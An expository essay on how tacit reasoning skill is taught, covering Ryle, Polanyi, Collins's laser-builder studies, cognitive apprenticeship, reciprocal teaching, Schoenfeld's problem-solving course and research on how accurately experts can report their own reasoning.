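# Cognitive apprenticeship and tutorials as ways of teaching tacit reasoning skill

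## What is tacit reasoning skill, and why might it need a teacher?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The usual examples are physical, such as balancing on a bicycle, but philosophers and sociologists have long applied the idea to thinking as well. Someone who reasons well about abstract questions seems to know more than the rules of logic and the literature. They also have a sense of which step in an argument to distrust and which line of inquiry will probably go nowhere. Tacit reasoning skill is this kind of judgement.

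Universities try to teach tacit reasoning skill through a few old formats. In a lecture, one person explains a subject while the audience mostly listens. In a tutorial, a tutor meets regularly with one to a few students about work they have prepared. In a seminar, a group discusses a text or paper, and often one member presents an argument that the others try to refute. In supervision, a more experienced researcher guides a learner's own research over the long term. Educational researchers have added cognitive apprenticeship, a set of six methods for teaching a thinking skill the way a master teaches a craft, in which the expert makes their reasoning audible or visible to the learner. All of these except the lecture take a lot of an experienced person's time per learner. That matters to any small field that trains people mainly through mentors, such as conceptual alignment research, which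 is work on making AI systems safe that relies mainly on argument, definition and theory rather than experiments on models.

### One argument, two readers

Suppose a first-year student and a philosopher with twenty years' practice read the same short argument. It is against the view that an action is intelligent only if the agent first intelligently considers a rule for doing it. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly, so on this view they would need a second rule for considering the first intelligently, a third for considering the second, and so on. Nobody could ever begin to act intelligently, so the view is false.

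The student follows each step of the argument and finds none of the fallacies listed in her logic textbook. She objects that many people, such as learner drivers, do recite rules to themselves. This is true, but the argument denies only that they always have to. The philosopher instead questions the assumption that a rule can guide an action only through a separate act of considering it, since the regress can't start without that assumption. The objection worth pursuing is that knowledge of a rule might guide people without their calling it to mind.

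The philosopher and the student are reading the same sentences and have the same rules of inference. A textbook can list those rules, the known fallacies, and even a maxim such as "look for the premise that nobody defends". The philosopher could also tell the student what she missed this time, but it would be much harder to tell her how to find the weak place in the next argument.

### Knowing how and knowing that

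The argument in the example comes from Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), which he presented to the Aristotelian Society in London. It concerns the same gap that separates the two readers. Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do things. His opponents, whom he called intellectualists, thought that skilled action gets its intelligence from contemplating truths. He compared their view to a world in which everyone hopes to borrow money and nobody has any to lend.

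One of Ryle's illustrations is a chess player whose stronger opponent tells him every rule and tactical maxim they can think of. He can recite them all on demand and may still play stupidly, because the right maxim may not occur to him at the right moment, or he may not see that it fits the position. Another illustration, taken from Lewis Carroll, concerns reasoning itself. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the proposition that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too and still does not see that the conclusion follows. More propositions of the same sort will not help, because the pupil lacks the ability to move from some truths to another. For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference just is having that ability, and it shows in drawing valid inferences and catching bad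 ones.

Rules are still useful to novices. Ryle called them "banisters for toddlers" and thought they belonged in beginners' manuals. He allowed that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he denied that hearing the explanation makes the hearer skilled. People acquire a skill through exercises, "corrected by criticisms and inspired by examples and precepts", and he counted philosophy among the subjects that teachers can inculcate but not impart. He distinguished this sort of training from drill. A circus seal learns a trick by drill and performs it blindly, whereas a recruit who learns to read maps comes to judge his own performance and correct his own mistakes. Ryle also noticed that having a skill doesn't make someone able to pass it on, since advising people well takes separate powers of abstraction and expression, so an excellent philosopher may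 be a poor tutor.

Philosophers have since debated the objection that the experienced reader spotted. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the question in 2001 with a new intellectualist theory, and further theories have followed on both sides (Navarro, 2021, *Knowing how to*). Some intellectualists now hold that knowledge of truths can inform behaviour without deliberation, which would stop the regress. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, replies that this leaves skilled people's success mysterious, because the theory doesn't explain why the right piece of knowledge informs their behaviour properly and at the right time.

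The dispute is still open, but it matters less for teaching than one might expect. Intellectualists also have to explain the player who can recite every maxim and still plays badly. They can say that he does not really grasp the maxims, or does not grasp them in the right way. On either theory, telling him the maxims is not enough to make him play well.

### Why experts might be unable to tell

Ryle said little about why a skilled person's knowledge is so hard to get at, but Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, traced the difficulty to how attention works. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*. A person attends to one thing while relying on awareness of many others. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. People also recognise a face by relying on features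 they could not list. Similarly, experts who turn their attention to the clues they rely on temporarily stop using them as clues.

Polanyi extended this from bodily skills to intellectual ones, and his main example was medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is no use to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. He thought identifying a plant or an insect was a similar skill, which people learn "only by practicing it under a teacher's guidance". If philosophical judgement resembles diagnosis, an experienced reader recognises a weak premise much as a doctor recognises measles. The comparison is limited because doctors often find out later whether they were right, from a laboratory test or the course of the illness, and philosophers seldom get such definite feedback.

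Polanyi considered the objection that people do teach skills and so must be able to convey them. He answered that instruction works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, and that through this effort the pupil discovers something the teacher did not manage to say. He gave a similar answer about motion studies, which break a skill into its component movements. These studies may help in training, but the learner still has to find the knack of putting the movements together. So his position leaves a place for explanation, because taking a performance apart can deepen someone's understanding of it, provided they then put it back together.

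In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) discussed how people judge whether someone's expression of feeling is genuine. People often disagree about this and cannot prove their view to each other, yet some are better judges than others. Wittgenstein held that some people can learn such knowledge, through experience rather than by taking a course. Another person can teach them if he "from time to time" gives them "the right tip". There are also rules, but they do not form a system, and only experienced people can apply them correctly.

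A good tutor seems to do something similar with an essay, letting the student work and commenting when it will help. Wittgenstein, however, was writing about judging people, not philosophical arguments. He expected better judges of people to make more correct predictions, so their skill can be checked. It is much less clear what a better judge of philosophical arguments predicts.

### The laser builders

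Ryle, Polanyi and Wittgenstein argued from examples, but Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied how a skill spreads in practice. The skill was building a TEA laser, a gas laser that operates at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

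*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and a considerable literature already existed. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Go-betweens were no help. Respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

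Even direct contact often failed at first, partly because the successful builders did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A group that tried to follow this could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

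The study is weaker evidence for knowledge that nobody can put into words than it first looks, because some of the scientists deliberately held back what they knew. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove that its authors did the work but never enough to let anyone else do it, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins also said he had picked a field that suited his thesis. It was new, so few people had learned its tricks as students, and it was experimental, so the skill was visible in objects. Other surveys had found that theoreticians were not conscious of learning much outside formal publications. Collins replied that people can fail to notice an important source of their knowledge. That is reasonable, but his extension from lasers to theory therefore rests on his philosophical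 argument and not on his interviews.

A later case is similar. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire, once set vibrating, rings for an extraordinarily long time, and no Western laboratory could reproduce their figures. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow group that spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted one of the Russians for a week. They still failed, in part because the crystal he left with them was poor. In June 1999, after he had returned with another crystal and worked with them for a further week, they got a result in the Russian range. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so by then the technique could be taken to a new laboratory without the Moscow group's help.

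### Unstated or unsayable?

In the sapphire paper, Collins defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but "cannot", or have not, set out in words and diagrams. These two cases have very different consequences for teaching, and he later separated them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, which divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but have not, because they are keeping it secret or because it does not occur to them that anyone needs telling. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle; science may be able to describe it, but the description does not help the cyclist. Collective tacit knowledge, such as a baker's sense of how imperfect a loaf can be and still pass, comes from belonging to a social group.

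In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins replied to reviewers of that book that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He conceded that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was only relational. He added that all three kinds feel alike to the learner, who usually acquires them together.

The philosopher's judgement in the opening example is probably a mixture too. Some of it may be information she has never bothered to pass on, for instance that people have tried the learner-driver objection many times and got nowhere, and a good set of notes could supply that. Her sense of which difficulties are serious and which are quibbles looks more like the baker's sense of an acceptable loaf, and learning it would seem to require time among people who already have it.

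A sceptic could take the concession about the laser builders much further and argue that most so-called tacit knowledge is merely unstated. The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the idea and proposed to rebuild the way their profession used it. The philosophical article *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a different doubt. Some laser builders succeeded because they had copied a short electrical lead from an existing design without knowing that its length mattered, and it is hard to see who knew anything about the lead, tacitly or otherwise. Tacit knowledge also becomes explicit. Collins himself described how scientists come to recognise what they had been doing unawares and can then pass it on without meeting, and he suggested that a small addition to experimental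 reports would help others repeat the work. If the sceptic is right, a better handbook could replace a good part of supervision at lower cost.

How far the sceptic is right depends on how much experts can say about their own reasoning when pressed, which experiments can test. But the sceptical case does not affect Ryle's argument, which never assumes that any knowledge is impossible to put into words. His chess player has memorised the complete handbook but still needs practice and feedback on his mistakes. In chess the game itself provides some of that feedback, and in elementary logic the answers at the back of the book do. An essay on free will has no answer key, so the case for a human teacher seems strongest there, and it would hold even if every expert could write down everything they knew.

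### How researchers measure teaching

Collins could tell when knowledge had passed from one laboratory to another because the second laboratory's laser worked. Researchers who study teaching usually have to compare groups of students instead. They report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If students with a tutor average 65 on a test, students in a lecture course average 60, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5.

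If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an effect size can be converted into a percentile. With an effect size of zero, the average tutored student is at the 50th percentile of the lecture group. With an effect size of 0.2, that student does better than about 58 per cent of the lecture group, rising to 69 per cent at 0.5, 84 per cent at 1 and 98 per cent at 2.

Such a figure is weak evidence about teaching unless the groups were alike to begin with. The standard safeguard is random assignment, in which a lottery decides who gets which kind of teaching, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. Without it, results may differ because of whom an institution admitted or chose rather than how it taught them, which is called a selection effect. A university that teaches by tutorial and also takes the strongest applicants would produce good reasoners even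 if its tutorials taught them nothing.

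## How does cognitive apprenticeship make an expert's thinking visible?

Watching an expert at work is a good way to learn tacit skill when the work is visible, as it is in a tailor's shop. The apprentice sees the master pin and sew, and both can see if a seam puckers. Watching a mathematician or a writer helps much less, because most of their work happens in their heads and only the finished proof or essay reaches the page.

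In *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, Collins, Brown and Newman (1987) proposed a way round this. (This is Allan Collins, a cognitive scientist, not the Harry Collins who studied the laser builders.) Their report became a book chapter in 1989. In 1991, Collins and John Seely Brown restated the proposal with Ann Holum in an article, also titled *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, for the magazine of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT).

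### From the tailor's shop to the classroom

Collins and colleagues based their picture of traditional apprenticeship on the work of the anthropologist Jean Lave, who had studied a tailoring shop in West Africa. Apprentices there watched a master, tried the work with help, and then did more and more of it alone. Collins and colleagues thought two features of the craft made this possible. The process is visible, so the master can correct a movement as the apprentice makes it. Apprentices can also see fairly plainly from the garment what went wrong in the making, so they learn to catch their own mistakes. It is much harder for a writer to tell from a bad essay which of her thoughts led to the problem.

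Students and their teacher can't see each other's thinking, so the teacher corrects the students' answers and not the reasoning behind them.

The AFT article asks teachers to make three changes. The most important is that teachers and students should both make their thinking visible. Teachers also have to put abstract tasks in a setting that makes sense to students. Unlike a tailor's apprentice, who knows what trousers are for, a pupil may have no idea what algebra is for. Finally, teachers have to vary the tasks and get students to say what the tasks have in common, because schools want students to use what they learn on unfamiliar problems, while a tailor needs only the skills of tailoring. Teachers do have the advantage of being able to choose each task for what it teaches, while an apprentice practises whatever customers order.

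Collins and his co-authors did not mean cognitive apprenticeship to replace lectures and books. They thought both were good ways to learn facts and concepts, and that an active reader learns things "that apprenticeship can never teach", but that few people become active readers without help.

### Six methods and one argument

The six teaching methods are the core of the proposal. Suppose a tutor wants to teach a student to find the weakest premise in a short argument, and he starts with one that goes back to Epicurus:

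1. Something is bad for a person only if that person experiences it.
2. Dead people experience nothing.
3. So being dead is not bad for the dead person.

The tutor begins with modelling, which means doing the task in front of her and saying what he is thinking. He first doubts the second premise, since people who believe in an afterlife reject it. Then he drops that objection, because the argument would be just as interesting if the author addressed it only to people who think death is the end. The first premise is a claim about everything that is bad for people, so he can test it on something other than death. He thinks of a man whose friends mock him behind his back for years, and who never finds out. That seems bad for the man. But the author might reply that he could have found out, and might weaken the premise to say that a bad thing must be something the person could experience. The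 weakened premise would still imply that being dead isn't bad, since no one could experience it. The tutor concludes that the first premise is the weak one, but that his example has not yet refuted it.

A model answer would probably have contained only the false-friends example. Allan Collins (1989), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship and Instructional Technology*, pointed out that students mostly see worked solutions, which leave out the false starts and dead ends. During modelling, the student's task is to form a picture of the whole task before she tries it, and she is likely to watch more closely if she knows her turn is next.

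In coaching, the student works while the tutor watches and comments. Say the new argument is that only harmful acts are wrong, and breaking a promise to a dead person harms nobody, so breaking such a promise is not wrong. The student rejects the second premise because the dead person's family might find out and be hurt. The tutor asks her to suppose that nobody ever finds out, and she sees that her objection relied on a detail the argument's author can change. Allan Collins thought this kind of help worked because it addresses a difficulty the student actually has while she is still aware of what was guiding her.

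If she can't get started, the tutor can do part of the job for her, which is called scaffolding. He might number the premises, or give her a card with a few questions on it, such as which premise makes the most general claim and what the author would say in reply. He has to diagnose what she cannot yet do, or he will either miss the problem or solve it for her. He then fades the support, first by taking away the card and later by giving her a page of ordinary prose in which she has to find the premises herself, including any that the author left unstated.

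Articulation means getting the student to put her reasoning into words. She might say she picked a premise because many philosophers reject it. The tutor could then ask whether an unpopular premise is always weak. Neither of them may have noticed until he asked that she was using popularity as her test. He could also have her criticise another student's choice, since that forces her to say what makes one choice better than another.

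In reflection, the student compares how she worked with how a better reasoner worked. Allan Collins explained this with tennis. A coach can imitate a player's swing, film it for comparison with an expert's, or put reflective tape on the elbow, wrist and racquet so that their movement stands out on film. For an argument, a short account of the decisions that mattered serves the same purpose as the tape. It might show that the tutor gave up his first objection within a minute, while the student defended hers for a quarter of an hour.

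The last method is exploration, in which the student works alone and chooses the problem as well as solving it. She might search her reading for an argument worth attacking and decide whether its weakest premise is weak enough to matter. Students do not automatically know how to explore a subject productively, so the AFT article recommends teaching that too, by setting a general goal and letting students revise it when they find something more interesting.

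### What to teach, in what order and in what company

Besides methods, the framework covers content, sequence and sociology. Under content, Collins and colleagues said that schools concentrate on domain knowledge, the facts, concepts and procedures in textbooks. Experts also have heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as testing a general premise on an unrelated case. They have control strategies for managing their own work, such as deciding when to abandon one approach for another, as the tutor did when he dropped the afterlife objection. Finally, they have learning strategies, such as finding readers who can criticise a draft helpfully and explain why, a skill that Collins and colleagues said most people lack.

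Their first principle of sequencing is to teach the whole before the parts. The apprentices Lave studied sewed garments together from precut pieces before they learned to cut the cloth, so they already knew what each piece was for. Tasks should then become more complex, as when the apprentices made drawers, which have straight seams and no pockets, before blouses with collars. Tasks should also become more varied, so that learners discover where a technique fails. A philosophy tutor who followed this advice would have a beginner assess a complete but simple argument before drilling her on ambiguous terms.

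The framework's sociology concerns the people around the learner. Apprentices in a busy shop see several masters and learn that experts work in different ways. They also see apprentices slightly ahead of them, which gives them a realistic idea of what comes next. Collins and his co-authors wanted classrooms to copy this with realistic tasks, constant talk about the work, cooperation, and motivation from the work itself rather than from grades. The 1987 version also included competition, with a warning that students should compare how they worked rather than what they produced, though they rarely compare how they worked. The 1991 version dropped competition.

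### Reciprocal teaching

Collins and his co-authors drew much of this from three existing programmes, which they called "success models". The best documented is described in *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Fostering and Comprehension-Monitoring Activities* (1984), by Palincsar and the psychologist Ann Brown (not John Seely Brown). They worked with seventh-grade students, aged about twelve or thirteen, who could read words fluently but understood little of what they read.

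A teacher and a few students silently read a paragraph, and one of them then acts as teacher for that paragraph. That person asks a question about the main point, summarises the paragraph, clears up anything confusing, and predicts what will come next if there is a reason to. Good readers do these things in their heads. The adult goes first, and the students gradually take over.

Palincsar and Brown's transcripts show scaffolding and fading clearly. A boy they called Charles could not form a question on the first day. The teacher composed one about pit vipers for him to repeat, and he needed several attempts. On the fourth day she waited until he had most of the words, then finished the question. On the seventh she only told him how to begin, and by the fifteenth he was forming questions on his own.

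In the first study, 24 poor readers formed four groups of six. Palincsar taught one group in pairs, using reciprocal teaching, for about 20 half-hour sessions. An adult showed the second group how to find the answers to questions in a text, a common remedial method. The third group took the daily tests without any teaching, and the fourth stayed in its normal reading class. For each daily test, students read a new passage alone and answered ten questions from memory.

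Before the sessions began, no student in the reciprocal teaching group averaged more than 40 per cent on the daily tests. Within about twelve days, five of the six had reached a steady 70 to 80 per cent, close to the 75 per cent that average readers scored on the same passages. The sixth rose from 10 to 50 per cent. All six kept their gains eight weeks after the sessions ended. Neither of the other groups that took the daily tests improved reliably. The reciprocal teaching students also rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent on tests in their ordinary science and social studies classes, and they did not know that these tests were part of the study.

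Their gains on unfamiliar tasks were less even. They became better at condensing texts and at spotting sentences that did not fit a story. They showed no reliable advantage as a group over the untreated students in predicting a teacher's questions. When they had to pick out the most important lines of a story, their choices were as random after the training as before. Palincsar and Brown thought this last test was too hard to detect small improvements. They may be right, but it was also the test that came closest to measuring judgement about what matters.

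Four of the six made large gains on a standardised reading test, and the group's average gain was 15 months of reading age. That figure is weak evidence because the school gave the first test to whole groups, while an investigator gave the second to one student at a time, and no untreated group took the second test for comparison. The study was also small. Palincsar and Brown matched the groups but did not report assigning students at random, and they ran two of the groups about six months after the others.

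In a second study, four volunteer teachers used the method with their own reading groups, 21 students in all, after three training sessions. Scores rose from about 40 to about 80 per cent. There was no untreated group this time, but the result suggests that the method did not depend on Palincsar's own teaching skill.

Over the next decade, other researchers ran controlled comparisons of reciprocal teaching, and the results depended heavily on the test. On tests the researchers had written themselves, the median effect size was 0.88, which means the average student with reciprocal teaching would do better than about 81 per cent of the comparison group. On standardised tests, it was 0.32, which lowers that figure to about 63 per cent. The researchers' own tests probably resembled the training more closely. Teachers who write a test of philosophical judgement to evaluate their own teaching are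 likely to have the same problem.

### Cue cards for writers

Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter, who designed the second programme, had noticed that children write down ideas as they come and stop when they run out. They called this "knowledge telling". Experienced writers plan and revise, and their ideas change in the process. Reading good prose does not teach children to work like this, because the finished text does not show the planning or revision.

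Scardamalia and Bereiter made cards with some of the prompts that experienced writers silently give themselves. Some cards help the writer find a new idea, improve one, or elaborate it, and others help with setting goals or pulling the essay together. One card reads "But many readers won't agree that…", and another reads "A criticism I should deal with in my paper is…".

The teacher first uses the cards herself, on a topic the students have chosen, often because it will be hard for her. In one recorded example, she has to argue that today's rock stars are more talented than the musicians of long ago. She admits she knows nothing about rock stars, names two who are about her own age, and decides she can't argue the case. Then she uses a card and asks what "talent" means and whether it includes doing acrobatics on stage, which gives her a way to begin her argument. Next, each student plans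 an essay aloud with the cards while the class points out problems, such as a plan that doesn't fit the writer's stated goal. Later the teacher withdraws the cards.

Collins and colleagues summarised the results. In studies of revision with elementary school pupils, the full set of supports led nearly every pupil to revise better, and pupils changed their ideas, as opposed to their wording, ten times as often. In a study of planning, students who had learned with the cards spent ten times as long planning. They also reflected more when they thought aloud, even without the cards. When they had unlimited time to plan, judges rated the thought in their essays significantly higher than in a comparison group's essays.

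The last result is the most relevant to philosophy, because the judges assessed the quality of ideas rather than counting correct answers. But it is hard to know how much weight to give it, because the summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and a tenfold increase in planning means little if students hardly planned before.

### Schoenfeld's problem-solving course

In the third programme, Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who studied how people learn mathematics, taught college students heuristics he had adapted from George Polya's work on problem solving. He also demonstrated how to use them. In one demonstration, he takes a polynomial P, whose first and last coefficients are not zero, and a polynomial Q with the same coefficients in reverse order. The problem is to find how the roots of P and Q are related. A root is a value of x that makes a polynomial equal zero.

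Schoenfeld says that he has no general method for this, so he will try simple cases. He writes the formula for the roots of a quadratic and of its reverse. The two expressions have the same numerator, which looks suggestive, but he can't see how to use it and gives himself a minute or two before trying something else. He looks at linear polynomials, where the two roots are reciprocals, but doesn't find this very significant. Then he picks quadratics that are easy to factor. The roots of x² + 5x + 6 are −2 and −3, and those of 6x² + 5x + 1 are −1/2 and −1/3, so they are reciprocals again. A harder example also gives reciprocal roots, and he now has a conjecture.

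His first idea for a proof looks messy, so he stops and asks what it means for r to be a root of P. It means that P(r) = 0. He needs to show that Q(1/r) = 0, so he substitutes 1/r into Q and finds that Q(1/r) = P(r)/rⁿ, where n is the degree of the polynomials. That is zero, since P(r) is zero and r is not. The written proof takes a few lines. Afterwards, in what he called a post-mortem, he goes back over the two decisions that led to the proof, which were choosing examples he could factor and returning to the definition of a root.

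Schoenfeld had chosen that problem to display a particular heuristic, so the demonstration was partly staged. But he also began each class by offering to attempt a difficult problem that the students had brought. Sometimes he floundered, and the students saw an expert get stuck and decide what to do about it. They also learned that getting stuck was no sign of incompetence. Of all these practices, this is probably the closest to what a philosophy student would need to see, since a tutor who has taught an argument for years no longer has to search for its weak point.

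Students first met problems they could not solve, and then learned a heuristic that solved them. For the next week, about a third of their problems required it. After that they needed it only occasionally, and the other problems were ones where it did not help, so they had to recognise when to use it. While they worked in small groups, Schoenfeld went round asking what they were doing, why, and how it would help them find a solution. In time they began to ask themselves these questions.

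Collins and colleagues say Schoenfeld's experiments showed that learning the heuristics significantly improved students' problem solving, but they give no scores. Schoenfeld later concluded that students also needed control strategies and more useful beliefs about mathematics. His students could also check whether the roots were reciprocals, but nobody can check a verdict on Epicurus's premises that way.

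### Which part does the work?

Palincsar and Brown described their studies as "multiply confounded". Their students learned four reading strategies through reciprocal teaching, so the improvement might have come from the strategies, the teaching method or both. Adult attention alone is an unlikely explanation, since other students practised finding answers in the text with an adult and did not improve reliably. To separate the effects of the strategies from those of the teaching method, researchers would have to teach the same strategies in a different way, such as by demonstration alone. Palincsar and Brown had already begun such studies when they published. If the strategies accounted for most of the improvement, that would support the sceptic who expects a good handbook to replace much of a teacher's time.

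The difficulty is greater for cognitive apprenticeship as a whole, because it has six methods and three further dimensions. None of the three programmes was tested by comparing the whole package with the same content taught without it, or by removing one method at a time. Reciprocal teaching made little use of exploration, since the adults chose both the passages and the strategies. Collins and his co-authors also built the framework by studying programmes that already worked, so the success of those programmes isn't an independent test of it. Nearly thirty years after the AFT article, Kirschner and Hendrick (2020), in *"Cognitive Apprenticeship" Revisited*, still recommended the approach to teachers as a useful tool at certain moments. They explained the original case clearly but cited no trial of the full package.

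The approach also relies on experts being able to say what they are thinking, because a tutor who thinks aloud can show a student only the reasoning he can put into words. Collins and colleagues accepted that people may never make every strategy explicit. Partly for that reason, they had students watch and practise on real problems instead of only hearing strategies described.

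## How much of their own reasoning can experts put into words?

Much of the evidence comes from surgery, because researchers can compare what a surgeon tells trainees with a list of the steps in the operation. Surgical training relies heavily on experts giving complete descriptions. But research in several fields suggests that experts often leave out the judgements and decisions they make (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*).

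*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports how much three experts left out when teaching the cricothyrotomy, an operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed the experts teaching and compared their explanations with a reference list of 46 steps, compiled with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 10 of the 14 points of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions, and between three and four of the five decisions. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, for only about one action in eight.

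The researchers also interviewed the three teachers. The surgeons described an average of 20 steps from memory and 31 when prompted, so they could describe about 11 steps that they had first left out. They may have been unable to describe the other 15 steps on the list, or they may operate a little differently from the colleagues who helped with it. With only three teachers, the exact percentages don't mean much.

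### Why practice makes steps hard to report

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) explains such omissions by how memory works. People can report what they are attending to now and some of what they attended to earlier. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head has to hold intermediate results in mind, such as 7 × 45 = 315, and can report them. If she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from memory, so she has no steps to report.

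With practice, more tasks become like adding 3 and 4, where the answer comes without any noticeable steps. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run perhaps ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. A beginner may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert no longer notices. In one experiment they reviewed, people learned pairs of items, often by linking the two through a third. A group that practised for ten extra rounds reported fewer of these links.

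A philosopher with twenty years of practice may judge arguments in the same way. If so, a weak premise may simply look weak to her, and she can report her verdict but not how she reached it.

### Plausible explanations that are wrong

Experts can also give a fluent explanation that is false, which a student would find harder to detect than an omission. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that when people are asked why they did something, they often work out what would plausibly cause someone to act that way rather than consult any memory of their thinking, and that the result feels like introspection.

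In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. A tutor who has just marked a pile of essays could make the same mistake. He might say he disliked the fourth essay for its unsupported premise, when he also judged it more harshly because it followed an excellent third.

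Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a 1931 experiment on problem solving by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

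A later experiment tested when such explanations are accurate. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether it mentioned excellent grades or a spilt cup of coffee. They rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Other people guessed the effects of such details without seeing the file, and did about as well on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same common beliefs, which are accurate about intelligence. Critics later reanalysed the data and argued that the women did have some access to their own thinking.

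Professionals described their own reasoning somewhat more accurately than most of Nisbett and Wilson's subjects. When clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to each kind of evidence, their answers usually bore at least some relation to the weights inferred from their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson thought they might just be remembering rules they had learned in training. That would be a problem for modelling, because a tutor who explains a judgement by repeating textbook rules adds nothing to what the student can learn from the textbook.

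### Thinking aloud or explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had asked their subjects the wrong kind of question. Many subjects had to explain their behaviour some time afterwards, or compare it with the behaviour of people in another group, whom they had never thought about. By contrast, someone asked to say whatever is going through her mind while she works only has to voice what she is already attending to. Ericsson and Simon predicted that this would slow her down a little without changing how she thinks.

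Ericsson and Simon had good evidence that what people report thinking during a task matches their behaviour. In one card-sorting experiment, people said which rule they were following on each trial, and in all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. Ericsson and Simon also noticed that the people in Maier's study who failed to mention his hint had described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who remembered more than one step did mention it. Other writers had tended to overlook this.

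Explaining, however, can change the thinking it is meant to describe. In another study in their review, psychologists made clinical judgements in silence, and some of them later made a second series while explaining themselves to an experimenter. Explaining made them two or three times slower. They also weighed the evidence less consistently across the two series than colleagues who stayed silent both times. So a tutor who stops to justify every move may no longer be reasoning as he normally does, and his explanations are a poor record of his usual thinking. The effect can still be good for learners. Teenagers who had to say how figures were alike or different did better on a reasoning test, which is a reason to ask students to explain themselves.

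People who are thinking aloud tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding, so a student may hear least from an expert during the hardest steps. Some later experiments found that thinking aloud hindered people, mostly when they were recognising faces or solving puzzles that require sudden insight. In two studies with 201 people, thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on short verbal reasoning problems, which is more encouraging for philosophy.

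The two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people who never noticed an influence can only guess at it. On either view, a student can trust a tutor who says, while working, that he has just thought of a counterexample. The student has less reason to trust the tutor's explanation the next day of why a premise had struck him as weak, unless the reason was obvious at the time. This also supports Schoenfeld's practice of attempting problems he had not prepared, since an unfamiliar problem probably forces an expert back to slower steps that he can report.

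More recent evidence suggests that Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic about some choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

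Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more money for accurate answers, were clearly worse at estimating the participant's weights than the participant was. This suggests that participants were not merely inferring their weights from their own choices. They were worse at identifying how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47 per cent identified their method correctly, against about 17 per cent by chance. Some people were nearly perfect and others were worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would be accurate. A tutor's confidence that he knows how he thinks may therefore be a poor guide to how accurately he can describe his reasoning.

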